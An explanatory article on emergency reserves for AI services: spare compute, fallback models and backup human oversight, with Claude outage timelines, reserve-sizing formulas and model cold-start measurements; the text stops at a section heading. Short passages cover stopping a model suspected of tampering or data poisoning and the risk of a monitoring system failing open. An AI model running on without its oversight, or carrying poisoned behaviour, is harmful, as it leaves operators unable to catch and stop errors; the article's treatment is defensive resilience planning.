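# Standby reserves for AI systems in emergencies: spare compute, fallback models and backup oversight

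## What a standby reserve is and which emergencies it is for

A standby reserve for artificial intelligence (AI), or reserve capacity, is spare compute, models or staff that an organisation keeps available for emergencies. Compute means the specialised chips that run AI models, along with the power and networks that support them. The practice comes from disaster recovery, the branch of information technology that prepares companies to restore their applications and data after a fire, a power cut or an attack. Recovery is more complicated with AI because many organisations rent the model they depend on from a developer, and when the developer's service stops, they have no model of their own to restart.

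Users of Claude, a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic, were in that position on Tuesday 2 June 2026. According to Anthropic's public status page, *All Systems Operational* (2026), the company posted its first notice of an investigation at 06:04 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). It had identified the problem by 06:39, reported a fix at 10:42 and closed the incident at 11:49, five hours and 45 minutes after the first notice. *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026), Anthropic's separate incident report, lists four affected services: the chat site claude.ai, the programming tool Claude Code, the Console for developers' accounts, and the application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the models.

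Claude's chat page loaded normally, but any attempt to use it brought only error messages, according to The Independent's *Claude down* (2026). Software that called the API also received errors, wrote the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), which listed coding assistants, customer-support bots and data pipelines among the things that stop when a model provider fails. Nobody has published a count of the people affected. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic's Claude AI suffered a global outage?* gave a peak of just over 300 reports on Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, but that figure leaves out everyone who did not complain. The government version of Claude seemed unaffected, according to the live blog in Recently Heard's *Claude Is Down For Many* (2026). Another outage followed three weeks later, and TechRadar (2026) judged it definitely bigger.

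Anthropic took 35 minutes to find the problem and another four hours to report a fix. A customer who read at 06:39 that a fix was coming could not tell whether to wait ten minutes or until the afternoon. A customer with a standby reserve does not have to guess how long the fix will take.

### Three reserves that do not replace one another

Standby compute is spare chips, either idle or busy with work that can stop at once. A fallback model takes over when the usual one is unavailable, withdrawn or no longer trusted. Backup oversight is a group of people who have the tools to take over monitoring and stopping AI systems when the usual oversight fails.

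Spare chips alone would not have helped Claude's customers on 2 June, because Anthropic does not hand out the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC says in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that a company can keep copies of its prompts and outputs and a log of changes to its code, but can generate nothing new while the outside service is down. For that it needs another model that it has both the right and the technical means to run. An organisation that has downloaded a model with published weights still cannot serve its users until it finds enough chips to run the model.

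Without backup oversight, an organisation may have working chips and a working model that it ought not to switch on. Software usually monitors a model in service for dangerous requests or odd behaviour, and staff read the alerts and can shut the system down. When this oversight breaks, the organisation can fail closed, stopping the AI until the safeguard returns, or fail open, letting the AI run without it. Failing closed causes an outage that spare compute can't shorten. Failing open is most dangerous with agents, AI systems that take actions on their own. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on regulated firms in Britain, Shelby (2026) points out that the errors of an autonomous component spread at machine speed, before a person can step in.

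Shelby calls a service's dependency on AI substitutable if another model or provider could take over within acceptable time and effort, degradable if the service could revert to a manual process or fixed rules, and irreducible if the service stops working when the AI does. A customer-service chatbot is degradable as long as the firm keeps a contact centre large enough to absorb the calls. A machine-learning model that monitors payments becomes irreducible once the firm has scrapped the older rules engine and has no other way to do the work. A firm that lists the same people as both contact-centre staff and overseers has counted them twice, because the staff do the AI's work when it is unavailable, while overseers watch AI that is still running.

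How many firms need a fallback model is debatable. Yu thinks AI is still usually an accelerator and seldom a core part of an application, so after a disaster a company should first stabilize its critical services. This is sound advice for an internal chatbot, but it fits the payments model badly because the AI there is part of the critical service.

### How ready the reserve is and how fast it must work

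Engineers grade a reserve by how much work remains before it can take over. A hot standby is already running, with a second copy of the model loaded on powered chips and perhaps answering a share of the daily requests. A warm standby is partly prepared, for instance with the chips rented and the weights stored beside them but the software not yet started. A cold standby has to be set up from scratch, and may be only a stored copy of the weights and a set of instructions. The same grades apply to people. An overseer on shift with the dashboards open is hot, one on call at home is warm, and one who still needs training and access rights is cold. A hot standby costs the most because its chips or staff must be paid for around the clock. Moving work from the failed system to the reserve is called failover, and moving it back afterwards is called failback.

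The grade an organisation needs depends on two targets. The recovery time objective is the longest time a service may be down. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that a failure may destroy. A developer that saves a training run every four hours has in effect accepted a recovery point objective of four hours, because a crash just before the next save would destroy nearly four hours of work. In a chat service, the work at risk is the conversation in progress. As far as Yu is aware, neither login credentials nor the state of a conversation can simply pass to another model, so a user may have to start again even after the service is restored.

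Recovery times can vary widely within one provider, as they did in an outage on 5 June 2026. According to Anthropic, the outage began at 15:08 UTC, and Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes, Sonnet 4.6 after 75, Opus 4.8 after 111, Opus 4.7 after 124 and Opus 4.5 after 141. An Opus 4.5 customer with a recovery time objective of half an hour could have met it by switching to Opus 4.6, if there was enough capacity for everyone who switched. But nobody outside Anthropic could have known at 15:08 which model would recover first.

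Unlike a recovery time objective, which applies to a system, an impact tolerance applies to the service that customers receive. It is the greatest disruption to that service that a firm or its regulator has declared acceptable. As Shelby describes their rules, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority require firms to set a tolerance for each important business service and to stay within it under severe but plausible scenarios. The recovery time must be well within the tolerance, because people first need to notice the failure and decide to switch. For example, a bank might use an AI model to screen payments and tolerate four hours without them. If its staff need half an hour to notice a failure and another half hour to decide, the fallback must start within the remaining three hours. If the bank had waited for Anthropic to recover on 2 June, it would have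 exceeded its tolerance by an hour and three quarters.

Providers usually state reliability as availability, the share of time a service works. If A is that share, yearly downtime is (1 − A) × 8,760 hours, so 99% availability allows 87.6 hours, 99.9% about 8.8 hours and 99.99% about 53 minutes. On 10 June 2026 Anthropic reported 98.82% for claude.ai and 99.17% for the API over the previous 90 days, or roughly 25 and 18 hours of downtime. At the same rates, downtime over a whole year would be 103 and 73 hours. By 26 August the figures in Anthropic's *All Systems Operational* (2026) had risen to 99.36% and 99.46%, or about 14 and 12 hours of downtime in 90 days.

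These percentages don't show how heavily partial outages count. They also don't show how long each interruption lasts, which is what a recovery time objective sets a target for. A total of 8.8 hours a year could be one lost working day or about a hundred five-minute breaks. A cold standby might help with the lost day, but it would not start in time for the short breaks.

### The emergencies, by what is lost

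An organisation often knows what it has lost long before it knows why, so it makes sense to sort emergencies by the loss.

| What is lost | How it can happen | Which reserve meets it |
|---|---|---|
| A site or cloud region | Fire, power failure or network fault at a data centre | Standby compute somewhere else, with a copy of the model |
| A provider's service | Outage at the company that hosts the model | A fallback model from another provider or on the organisation's own chips |
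| Permission to use a model | Government order, end of a contract, withdrawal of the model | A fallback model that the same decision does not cover |
| Trust in a model | Signs of tampering or of poisoned training data | Overseers who stop the suspect model, then a fallback model of separate origin |
| The monitoring system | Failure of the logs, alerts or filters | Backup oversight with its own tools; until it is ready, the AI stops |
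| The staff | Illness, resignations, an attack that locks people out of their accounts | Backup oversight: trained stand-ins with working access |

The first two losses can happen together. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* reports that on 3 October 2025 an error at an upstream supplier set off a disruption of Claude that lasted two and a half hours. The error also exposed an unexpected problem in Anthropic's own infrastructure, which slowed the recovery. Customers could see only that the provider had stopped responding. They can contract with a second provider as a backup, but both providers may be down at once. ITPro reports that in early September OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of around two to three hours. It does not trace them to one source, so they may have been a coincidence rather than a common-cause failure,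 in which one event disables both the main system and its reserve.

A model can become unavailable while all the hardware still works, as happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn. Extra chips don't help in that case, and neither does a second host for the same model if the withdrawal applies to the model itself.

In most emergencies the aim is to get the model running again, but if the model may have been compromised, somebody must first stop it. The backups are suspect as well. Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia warns in ITPro's article that restoring the most recent backup may bring the poisoning back. The organisation may therefore have to restore an older copy and lose more work than its recovery point objective allows.

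Monitoring can also fail on its own. On 14 August 2026, an invalid security certificate made Anthropic's status page hard to reach for about three hours. The problem fell between two disruptions of Claude services, hours from either: one lasted from 23:42 UTC the night before until 00:50, and the other began at 20:00 that evening. A customer who relied on the status page as the alarm for its own failover would have had no alarm during those three hours.

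### Silent degradation

Silent degradation is harder to notice than a stopped service, because the service keeps answering on time and in the expected format while the answers get worse. Shelby compares it to grey failure in distributed systems, where a component neither fully works nor fully fails. The cause may be a change the provider made to the model or a shift in the cases the model receives. Shelby's example is a credit-scoring model used by a lender that is moving into a new group of customers. The model still scores every application promptly, so a tolerance that counts only hours of downtime is not breached, even as the scores become less and less accurate.

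Something similar happened to Claude in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the model intermittently lowered the quality of its responses between August and early September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to the model Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew in the last week, according to the status notice reproduced by Willison (2025). That fault lasted 30 days, while the outage of 2 June 2026 was over in under six hours. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that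 the drop in quality at first looked like normal variation in performance, and Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed inside the company for too long.

Automatic failover that waits for error codes or slow replies would not have activated at any point. Thoughtworks recommends monitoring how fast a model produces text, regional spikes in errors, and anomalies in the responses. Only monitoring for anomalies in the responses could catch a wrong answer that arrives at normal speed. Shelby wants the impact tolerance to cover correctness as well as downtime. The firm would regularly test the model on questions with known answers, and would decide in advance which score counts as a failure and triggers the switch to the fallback.

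Small faults make it hard to decide when to switch to a fallback model. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of test questions right, and a bug ruins one request in a hundred. Its expected score falls to 89.1%. With 1,000 questions, a healthy model's score varies by chance with a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, so roughly one healthy run in six would score that low. The firm would need about 4,400 questions to make the drop twice as large as the standard error. If it sets the score threshold for switching too high, false alarms will move work to a fallback model that may be worse than the slightly damaged original, but if it sets the threshold too low, the bad answers will continue.

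Shelby concedes that a firm can watch for degradation in models it hosts itself, but finds this considerably harder for a customer who rents a model through an outside interface, where the version may change without notice. A lower score on the test questions may come from a fault, an update or chance, and the customer has to decide whether to use the reserve before knowing which.

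## How to calculate how much reserve to hold

To decide how large a reserve should be, engineers usually start by dividing the service into equal units, such as data-centre sites, and calculating what share of the time enough of them will be running to meet demand.

### Counting spare sites

Suppose an organisation has n units, each of which works with probability p, and needs at least k of them. Adams, in *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a guide from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, gives the probability that at least k work:

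P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i units out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly i units work.

Suppose an AI service needs four sites to handle its busiest hour, and each site is available 99% of the time. If it has only four, all of them work 96.1% of the time (0.99⁴), so the service is short of capacity for about 345 hours a year. With five sites, all five work 95.1% of the time and exactly four work another 4.8%. The service then has enough capacity 99.90% of the time and is short for under nine hours a year. With six sites, it has enough capacity 99.998% of the time and is short for about ten minutes a year.

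With smaller units, the same protection takes less spare capacity. Ten smaller sites plus two spares would give the service 20% extra capacity and reach 99.98%, compared with 25% extra and 99.90% for the five-site version.

These results assume that units fail independently and that engineers can repair them independently, as the lecture slides for the University of Illinois' *Computer System Analysis* (2018) explain. The second assumption would not hold if all the sites shared one repair crew, because a second failed site would have to wait for the crew to finish with the first. The formula also counts an hour with three working sites as a failure, just like an hour with none, although three sites could still serve three-quarters of the peak load. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposed framework for spreading AI work over many machines, therefore recommends measuring how many requests a service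 completes on time during a disruption.

### When sites fail together

Independence is the weaker assumption. *DICOMPUTE* warns that replicas in different places may still share a login service or a channel for software updates, and then one fault can stop them all. Nuclear safety analysts have a simple way to put such common-cause failures into the sum, the beta-factor model. If Q is the probability that a unit is down, NRC's *Handbook Vol. 1*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, splits it in two:

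Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures that affect one unit alone, and the second covers failures that affect every unit at once. β is the second part's share of the total. With Q at 1% and β at 10%, each site is down on its own 0.9% of the time, and all sites are down together 0.1% of the time. The service's availability is the result of the k-of-n formula with p = 0.991, multiplied by 0.999.

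| Sites held (four needed) | Availability, independent failures | Hours short per year | Availability, β = 10% | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 345 | 96.4% | 320 |
| 5 | 99.90% | 8.6 | 99.82% | 15.7 |
| 6 | 99.998% | 0.2 | 99.90% | 8.9 |

With no spare site, shared failures slightly reduce the number of hours lost, because failures that coincide affect fewer hours than failures that are spread out. Once there are spares, shared failures cause most of the lost hours. Of the 15.7 hours lost each year with five sites, there are about seven when some sites work but too few, and almost nine when none does. A sixth site removes nearly all of the seven hours but none of the nine. A seventh would save about seven minutes a year, and no number of sites would lift availability above 99.9%.

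The model also lowers the estimated reliability of a single reserve site. A reserve that is available 99% of the time would be down during one in every hundred main-site failures if failures were independent, but during about one in nine with β at 10%.

The 10% is only an illustration. To estimate β, a provider needs a record of how many sites each past failure affected, but most incident studies sort failures by cause. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), for example, divides 156 serious incidents in language model serving into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. A provider can use those categories to look for shared causes, but can't estimate β from them.

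The beta-factor model also cannot represent a failure that hits several units but not all of them, such as a bad update that reaches three of six sites before somebody stops it. For its own plant models, NRC uses the alpha-factor model, which measures the share of failure events that hit exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. If a provider with six sites had logged 100 failure events, of which 92 hit one site, six hit two and two hit all six, its alpha factors for one, two and six sites would be 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. Estimating these factors takes a long record of failures, and the beta factor is still useful, according to the handbook, where information on shared failures is scarce.

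A single failure can justify revising the estimate. When one component at a nuclear plant has a defect that could also have affected identical components, NRC analysts adjust the probability of common-cause failure for the whole group. Likewise, an AI provider that finds a faulty software update at one site should assume that every reserve site that received the update is less likely to work when needed.

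### What another unit is worth

Choosing how many spares to buy means weighing the cost of holding them against the loss from running short. In operations research this is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Let H be the cost of holding one more unit for an hour, and L the loss from an hour in which the organisation needs that unit and does not have it. The organisation should add units as long as the probability of needing the next one is greater than H/L.

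H could be the hourly rent of an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip that is still widely used. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. L depends on what the chip does. If each missing chip-hour costs the organisation $500 in lost business and penalties, H/L is 4.50/500, or 0.9%.

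In the example with β at 10%, a fifth site would be both needed and working in about 3.5% of hours. That is well above the 0.9% threshold, so the fifth site is worth holding. The figure for a sixth is 0.08%, so the service should stop at five. Few organisations know L precisely, so it can be easier to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify each site. At $4.50 an hour, the fifth site pays for itself if a missing chip-hour costs more than about $130, and the sixth if it costs more than about $5,700.

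Both figures are far above the rent. A company that would lose only $9 of sales per chip-hour has a threshold of 50% and should keep no idle chips. Idle reserves make sense where an outage does damage out of proportion to the computing involved, as when a bank can't screen payments. They also make sense if the chips can earn money while they wait. If jobs that can be stopped immediately covered $4.00 of the $4.50 rent, the break-even loss for the fifth site would drop from about $130 to $14.

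H changes a lot over time, so a calculation made in one season may be wrong in the next. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, cites the data firm Silicon Data as putting the rent of an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 in August. Before that rise, H100 rents fell to about 23% below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), also from iXBT.

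Sources disagree on how much H100 rents have risen. The iXBT article reports a 54% rise since January, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports about 35%, using the same investment firm's figures. Long contracts usually cost less per hour. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* describes a five-year Chinese offer of 14.58 yuan (roughly two dollars) per chip-hour. At that price, the fifth site would break even at a loss of under $60.

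### Surviving the loss of the largest site

Grid operators size part of their reserve by the N-1 rule, which doesn't use failure probabilities. It requires a system of N parts to keep working after losing any one of them, including the largest. The *Disturbance Control Standard* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires operators to prepare a reserve at least as large as the most severe single loss they could suffer. After using the reserve, they must restore it within a set time, because until then they are unprotected against a second loss.

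An AI provider that needs 100 units of compute might have one site with 60 units and four with ten each. Under N-1, it must hold another 60 units to cover the loss of its largest site, and these must be elsewhere, since spare chips in the same building would go down with the rest. With five sites of 20 units each, it would need a reserve of only 20. Concentrated compute may be cheaper to build and better for training, but in this example it triples the reserve that N-1 requires.

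The provider could also decide in advance to drop some of its work, for example by pausing training runs. Grid planners have little freedom to do this, because NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* generally bars them from planning to cut off other customers when a single generator or line fails. If the AI provider needs only 50 units for essential services, it still has 40 after losing the large site and needs a reserve of only ten. A customer that sends every request to one outside provider would lose the whole service if that provider failed, so its N-1 reserve has to cover everything essential.

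N-1 gives too little protection when a system has many small parts. For a provider that needs 50 equal sites, the rule requires only one spare. If each site is available 99% of the time, the k-of-n formula gives a 90.8% chance that at least 50 of the 51 are working. An older standard for the western US grid, WECC's *Contingency Reserve*, guards against this by requiring a reserve equal to the largest single loss or to 3% of load plus 3% of generation, whichever is greater. A similar 6% minimum would give the provider three spare sites and raise that chance to 99.8%.

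Operators can also be wrong about what counts as one part. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States caused a series of voltage dips, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Nearby data centres switched to backup power, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid at once, according to NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances*. The grid's operators had not anticipated this. The data centres were separate customers, but their protective equipment reacted to the same dips, so they disconnected together. An AI provider with three sites in such an area should count them as one part when it applies N-1.

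The reserve standard waives the duty to recover on time when several losses together exceed the largest single loss. In a background document, NERC (2015) acknowledged that such events, "although unlikely, do occur", but considered a fixed recovery time too simple for dealing with them. The US energy regulator FERC approved the standard in 2017 and ordered a study of the risks from these larger losses.

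### Why accident records mislead under attack

The probabilities in these formulas come from accidents, which happen regardless of the service's condition, whereas an attacker can choose when to strike. In the five-site example, at least one site is down for about 430 hours a year, and the service has no spare during those hours. A random fault at another site will seldom fall in that time, but someone able to disable just one site can wait until another is down, or until demand peaks and L is at its highest.

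The attacker also chooses the target, and the best target is whatever the sites have in common. Anyone who steals an administrator's account that controls every site can shut them all down, so for that event the shared part is 100%. A β estimated from years of power cuts and broken disks would be far too low. If β is raised to 50% as a test, the five-site service is short for about 46 hours a year. A sixth site would reduce that by two hours, so the money would be better spent on making one of the existing reserves independent of the rest.

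Attacks can last longer than accidents too. If one attack every five years stopped all the sites for ten days, it would add an average of 48 hours of downtime a year, over five times what the six-site service loses in the table above. This frequency and duration are invented because there is too little data to estimate them. NERC's Cyber Attack Task Force noted that the electricity industry has much less experience with rare or unprecedented events than with hurricanes and ice storms. A joint report by NERC and the US Department of Energy, quoted in POWER Magazine's *NERC Report*, found that some of the coordinated attacks, pandemics and electromagnetic disturbances it covered had never occurred.

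A record of no attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. After ten years without one, the true rate could still be as high as about one every three years, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes attacks come at random, which they don't, and next year's attackers may have better tools than those of the past ten years.

### Stress scenarios

An organisation can instead calculate its reserve from a specific loss, without estimating how likely that loss is. It works out what would still be running after the loss, and the reserve it needs is the gap between that and what it has to keep running.

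Suppose a firm uses 100 servers, 40 of which run services with an impact tolerance of four hours. It keeps 60 servers at one site and 65 at another, all under one cloud account. If a fire destroys either site, at least 60 servers remain, which is more than enough for those services. If an attacker gains control of the account, the firm loses all 125 servers, so it needs 40 more elsewhere, under separate logins, that can take over well within four hours. If the developer withdraws the model, all 125 servers still work, but the firm needs a fallback model to run on them. The k-of-n formula misses the last two cases because it counts sites, and both sites are undamaged.

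After choosing a scenario, a firm still has to decide whether the reserve is worth its price. A reserve of forty servers with eight H100s each, at $4.50 per chip-hour, costs about $12.6 million a year. If the firm expects an account takeover to cost it $100 million without the reserve and almost nothing with it, the reserve is worth buying only if the yearly chance of a takeover exceeds 12.6%, or about one in eight. Nobody can calculate that chance, but the firm's managers can debate whether it is nearer to one in five or one in fifty, and look for a cheaper reserve if they think the chance is low.

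NERC's planning standard combines N-1 with scenarios. Planners must show that the grid would survive the loss of any single generator or line. They must also study extreme events, such as the loss of a major gas pipeline, the shutdown of several nuclear plants of similar design, or a "successful cyber attack". If they find that an event would cause cascading failures, they must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but the standard does not require them to build anything. An AI provider that copied this approach could study how an attack would defeat its systems without holding any reserve against one.

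Scenarios cover only what somebody thought of, and an attacker can choose something else. They also depend on knowing how each part will react. When NERC assessed 33,282 megawatts of data-centre load, grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. Knowing about a scenario also doesn't guarantee that anyone prepares for it. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026 data centres dropped three gigawatts of demand within seconds from PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States. That was twice the loss that NERC had investigated two years earlier.

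## Standby compute

The sizing methods above count a spare site as either working or down, so they leave out startup time. Even when all its chips work, a spare cluster can need minutes or hours to start serving users, depending on what its owner has prepared.

### What a spare cluster needs before it can serve

A spare cluster needs enough power and cooling to run all of its chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), at full load. It needs one network between the chips and another connecting the cluster to users. The serving software must work with both the chips and the model, and the model's weights must be stored where they can load quickly. The cluster also needs the encryption keys that unlock the weights, the credentials that open databases and logs, and users' data, such as accounts and saved conversations.

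| | Hot standby | Warm standby | Cold standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Serving some of the daily requests | Idle, or doing work that can stop | Switched off, or not yet rented |
| Power and cooling | In use | Available up to full load | Perhaps in use by other equipment |
| Network | Carrying users' requests | Connected and tested, without traffic | Still to set up |
| Software | Running | Installed, often already compiled for the chips | A stored copy |
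| Weights | In the GPUs' own memory | In the server's main memory or on its disk | In remote storage |
| Keys | In use | Issued and tested | Still to issue |
| User data | Copied continuously | Copied at intervals | In a backup |

A single missing requirement can delay the use of standby compute. For example, a cluster with its model loaded can't log anyone in if it lacks valid credentials for the account database. Power is easy to overlook because idle servers draw much less than busy ones, and a site may hold more servers than it can power when all of them are busy.

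A power cut can also make a warm standby slower to start, because main memory loses its contents and the weights have to be read from storage again. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the serving software started in 11 seconds when the weights were already in main memory. When they weren't, it took 138 or 201 seconds, depending on the type of storage.

### Loading the weights and starting the model

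A model with one trillion 8-bit parameters takes up about 1 terabyte (TB). Loading it from storage takes 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and 17 minutes at 1 GB/s. If twenty copies start at once and share 10 GB/s from the same storage, loading them takes 33 minutes.

Real loading is slower, because the software rarely uses the full speed of the hardware. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed the loading of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The hardware could move each GPU's share of the weights from main memory in about 1.2 seconds, but existing loaders took at least 45 seconds because they moved tens of thousands of pieces separately. Copying the model from a machine that already ran it was not always faster, because the usual software spent 10 to 110 seconds setting up connections before it sent anything.

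The team's own loader keeps the weights in one continuous block and copied them to other machines in the same rack in about a third of a second. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports taking 1.3 seconds to send a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs. Both results depend on very fast links between the machines, so they are of little use to an organisation whose only surviving copy of the weights is in another city.

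Loading the weights is only one step of a cold start. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) timed each step for a seven-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. The whole start took 74.3 seconds, of which loading the weights took only 6.9. Starting the program took 7.5 seconds and initialising the engine took 17.2. Compiling the model into code for the GPU took 24.4 seconds, and a trial run to find how much memory was left for users' requests took 12.6. The engine spent the remaining six seconds or so recording sequences of GPU operations so that it could replay them quickly.

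Loading the weights took at most 11% of the start-up time in the six models Kim's team tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that loading took 162 of the 236 seconds, or 69%, for a model with 235 billion. These results are consistent because the other steps took similar times, 67 seconds for the seven-billion-parameter model and 74 for the much larger one, although Yuan's team reused compiled code from earlier starts and Kim's did not. An organisation with a small fallback model therefore gains most from keeping the engine started and the code compiled, while one with a large model should first store the weights closer to the processors.

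Models start fastest when they have not been fully shut down. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Ant Group that puts an unused model to sleep, moving its weights to main memory and freeing its GPUs for other work. Full cold starts are the slowest. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) gives a lower bound on how long they take, since it leaves out delays from networks and remote storage.

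| Model | State at the start | Time until ready | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Weights in main memory, engine not started | 20 s | Kabakibo and colleagues |
| 1 to 14 billion | Weights on local disk, first start on that server | 57–85 s | Kim and colleagues |
| About 70 billion | Weights in storage | About 160 s | Yuan and colleagues |
| Over 400 billion | Weights in storage | About 300 s | Yuan and colleagues |
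| GLM-5.2 on eight GPUs | Cold | Over 240 s | Shi and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 on eight GPUs | Asleep, weights in main memory | About 4 s | Shi and colleagues |

Five minutes is short compared with the three hours that the bank in the earlier example had left, but far too long for a service that must be back within 30 seconds. Startup times also vary between software versions. Kabakibo's team started the same model on nine successive releases of vLLM, and the slowest took more than four times as long as the fastest, so an organisation should time its reserve again after each update. All these figures assume that the GPUs are available.

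### Idle chips, headroom and preemptible work

Idle chips are the simplest reserve to plan but the most wasteful. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of failures in AI clusters, models two kinds of spare server. Warm standbys stay powered on but idle, so they can replace a broken server quickly. Servers in a separate spare pool run other jobs, but somebody has to stop those jobs and set the servers up before using them as replacements.

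Headroom means running every site below its limit. Five sites at 80% load can lose one and still carry the whole service. This takes the same number of chips as running four sites at full load and keeping a fifth idle. The model is already loaded at every site, so there is no cold start, and a fault at any site shows up in daily use. But headroom shrinks as traffic grows, even if no one decides to reduce it. If demand rises by 10%, each site runs at 88%, and after losing one, the other four would have to carry 110% of their capacity.

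Extra power can help a group of chips make up for a failed one. When one GPU in a group of eight fails, the other seven each have 14.3% more work. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) proposes racks that can give the remaining GPUs up to 30% more power to run faster. This saves the cost of spare GPUs, but the site must have the additional power and cooling.

Operators can earn money from reserve GPUs by using them for preemptible work, which can be interrupted when the GPUs are needed. In Ant Group's system, batch jobs run on the GPUs of sleeping models. When a request arrives for a sleeping model, the software stops the batch model from accepting new requests, saves the unfinished ones or puts them back in the queue, frees the GPU memory and reloads the sleeping model. In a four-hour test on one machine, about 1% of users' requests waited 10 seconds or longer for the first word of an answer.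 Saving unfinished requests gave the batch job 22% more output per GPU than restarting them.

Larger systems already share GPUs in this way. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that running background work beside user requests on 8,054 GPUs raised utilisation by 34.6% and saved the equivalent of 2,170 GPUs. The background work yields to user requests in under a millisecond. How much this adds to an emergency reserve depends on what the company does with the savings. If it buys 2,170 fewer GPUs, its reserve does not grow.

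### Stopping a training run

A large training run occupies thousands of GPUs, so stopping it frees a great deal of compute. To continue later, the run needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, including the weights and the optimizer state (the running averages that training uses to adjust the weights). According to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, the state of Adam, a common optimizer, takes six times as much memory as the weights. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits each would then have 2 TB of weights and 12 TB of optimizer state. Saving it all over one 10 GB/s connection would take 23 minutes, but a thousand machines that each save their own part at 1 GB/s would finish in 14 seconds.

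Wan's team cites other training runs that saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes. At that interval, a sudden stop destroys 15 minutes of work on average. On 10,000 GPUs that is 2,500 GPU-hours, worth about $11,000 at the H100 price of $4.50 per GPU-hour used earlier. ByteDance's own system can save after every training step, which limits the loss to one step and slows the run by less than 0.9%.

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely wastes work. *SPARe* (2026) cites a formula for the interval that keeps a run productive for the largest share of the time:

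T = s + √(s² + 2s(f + r))

Here s is the time a save takes, f the time between failures and r the time a restart takes. If a save takes ten seconds, a restart takes ten minutes, and something fails every three hours, the best interval between saves is about eight minutes. A run that saves this often to guard against hardware faults would lose only about four minutes of work on average if an emergency stopped it.

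With some warning, a training run can avoid losing even that work. Cloud providers sell spot machines cheaply on the condition that they can reclaim them, and *Argus* (2026) tested training jobs that received two minutes' notice. The notice helped little when interruptions came about every two minutes, but emergencies would seldom interrupt training that often. The delay to the run costs far more than the lost work. If users need the 10,000 GPUs for ten hours, training falls behind by 100,000 GPU-hours, or $450,000 at the same price.

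Most large training runs need all of their GPUs at once, so a run stops if it loses a few. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design at Meta that avoids this. It divides the run into replicas of thousands of GPUs, each of which trains the whole model on different data. When one replica drops out, the others continue. Meta built the design to survive hardware failures, but an operator could in principle take a replica out on purpose and use its GPUs to serve users.

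The freed GPUs may still be unable to serve users. Meta's training network connects buildings so that GPUs can exchange data with one another, not with the public. Wan's team describes the front-end network between ByteDance's training machines and remote storage as low in bandwidth, and a cluster might have to load a serving model's weights over a similar network. Text answers need little bandwidth, so the more likely obstacles to delivering them are missing connections to login systems and databases, or a security boundary that deliberately keeps outside traffic away from the cluster.

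Every 1,000 kilometres of distance adds at least ten milliseconds to each exchange. A chat user would hardly notice, but an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a row would slow down. A contract or law may also forbid moving users' data to the country where the training cluster is.

Reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, is a better source of chips. The GPUs that generate the practice answers, called rollouts, already run serving software. Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks to train its first openly published model, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) uses rollout machines as warm standbys for training machines, but only when both are the same type and in the same data centre. An operator that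 wants to use rollout machines as standbys for its public service should likewise check that their chips and connections are suitable.

### How often clusters fail and how many spares they keep

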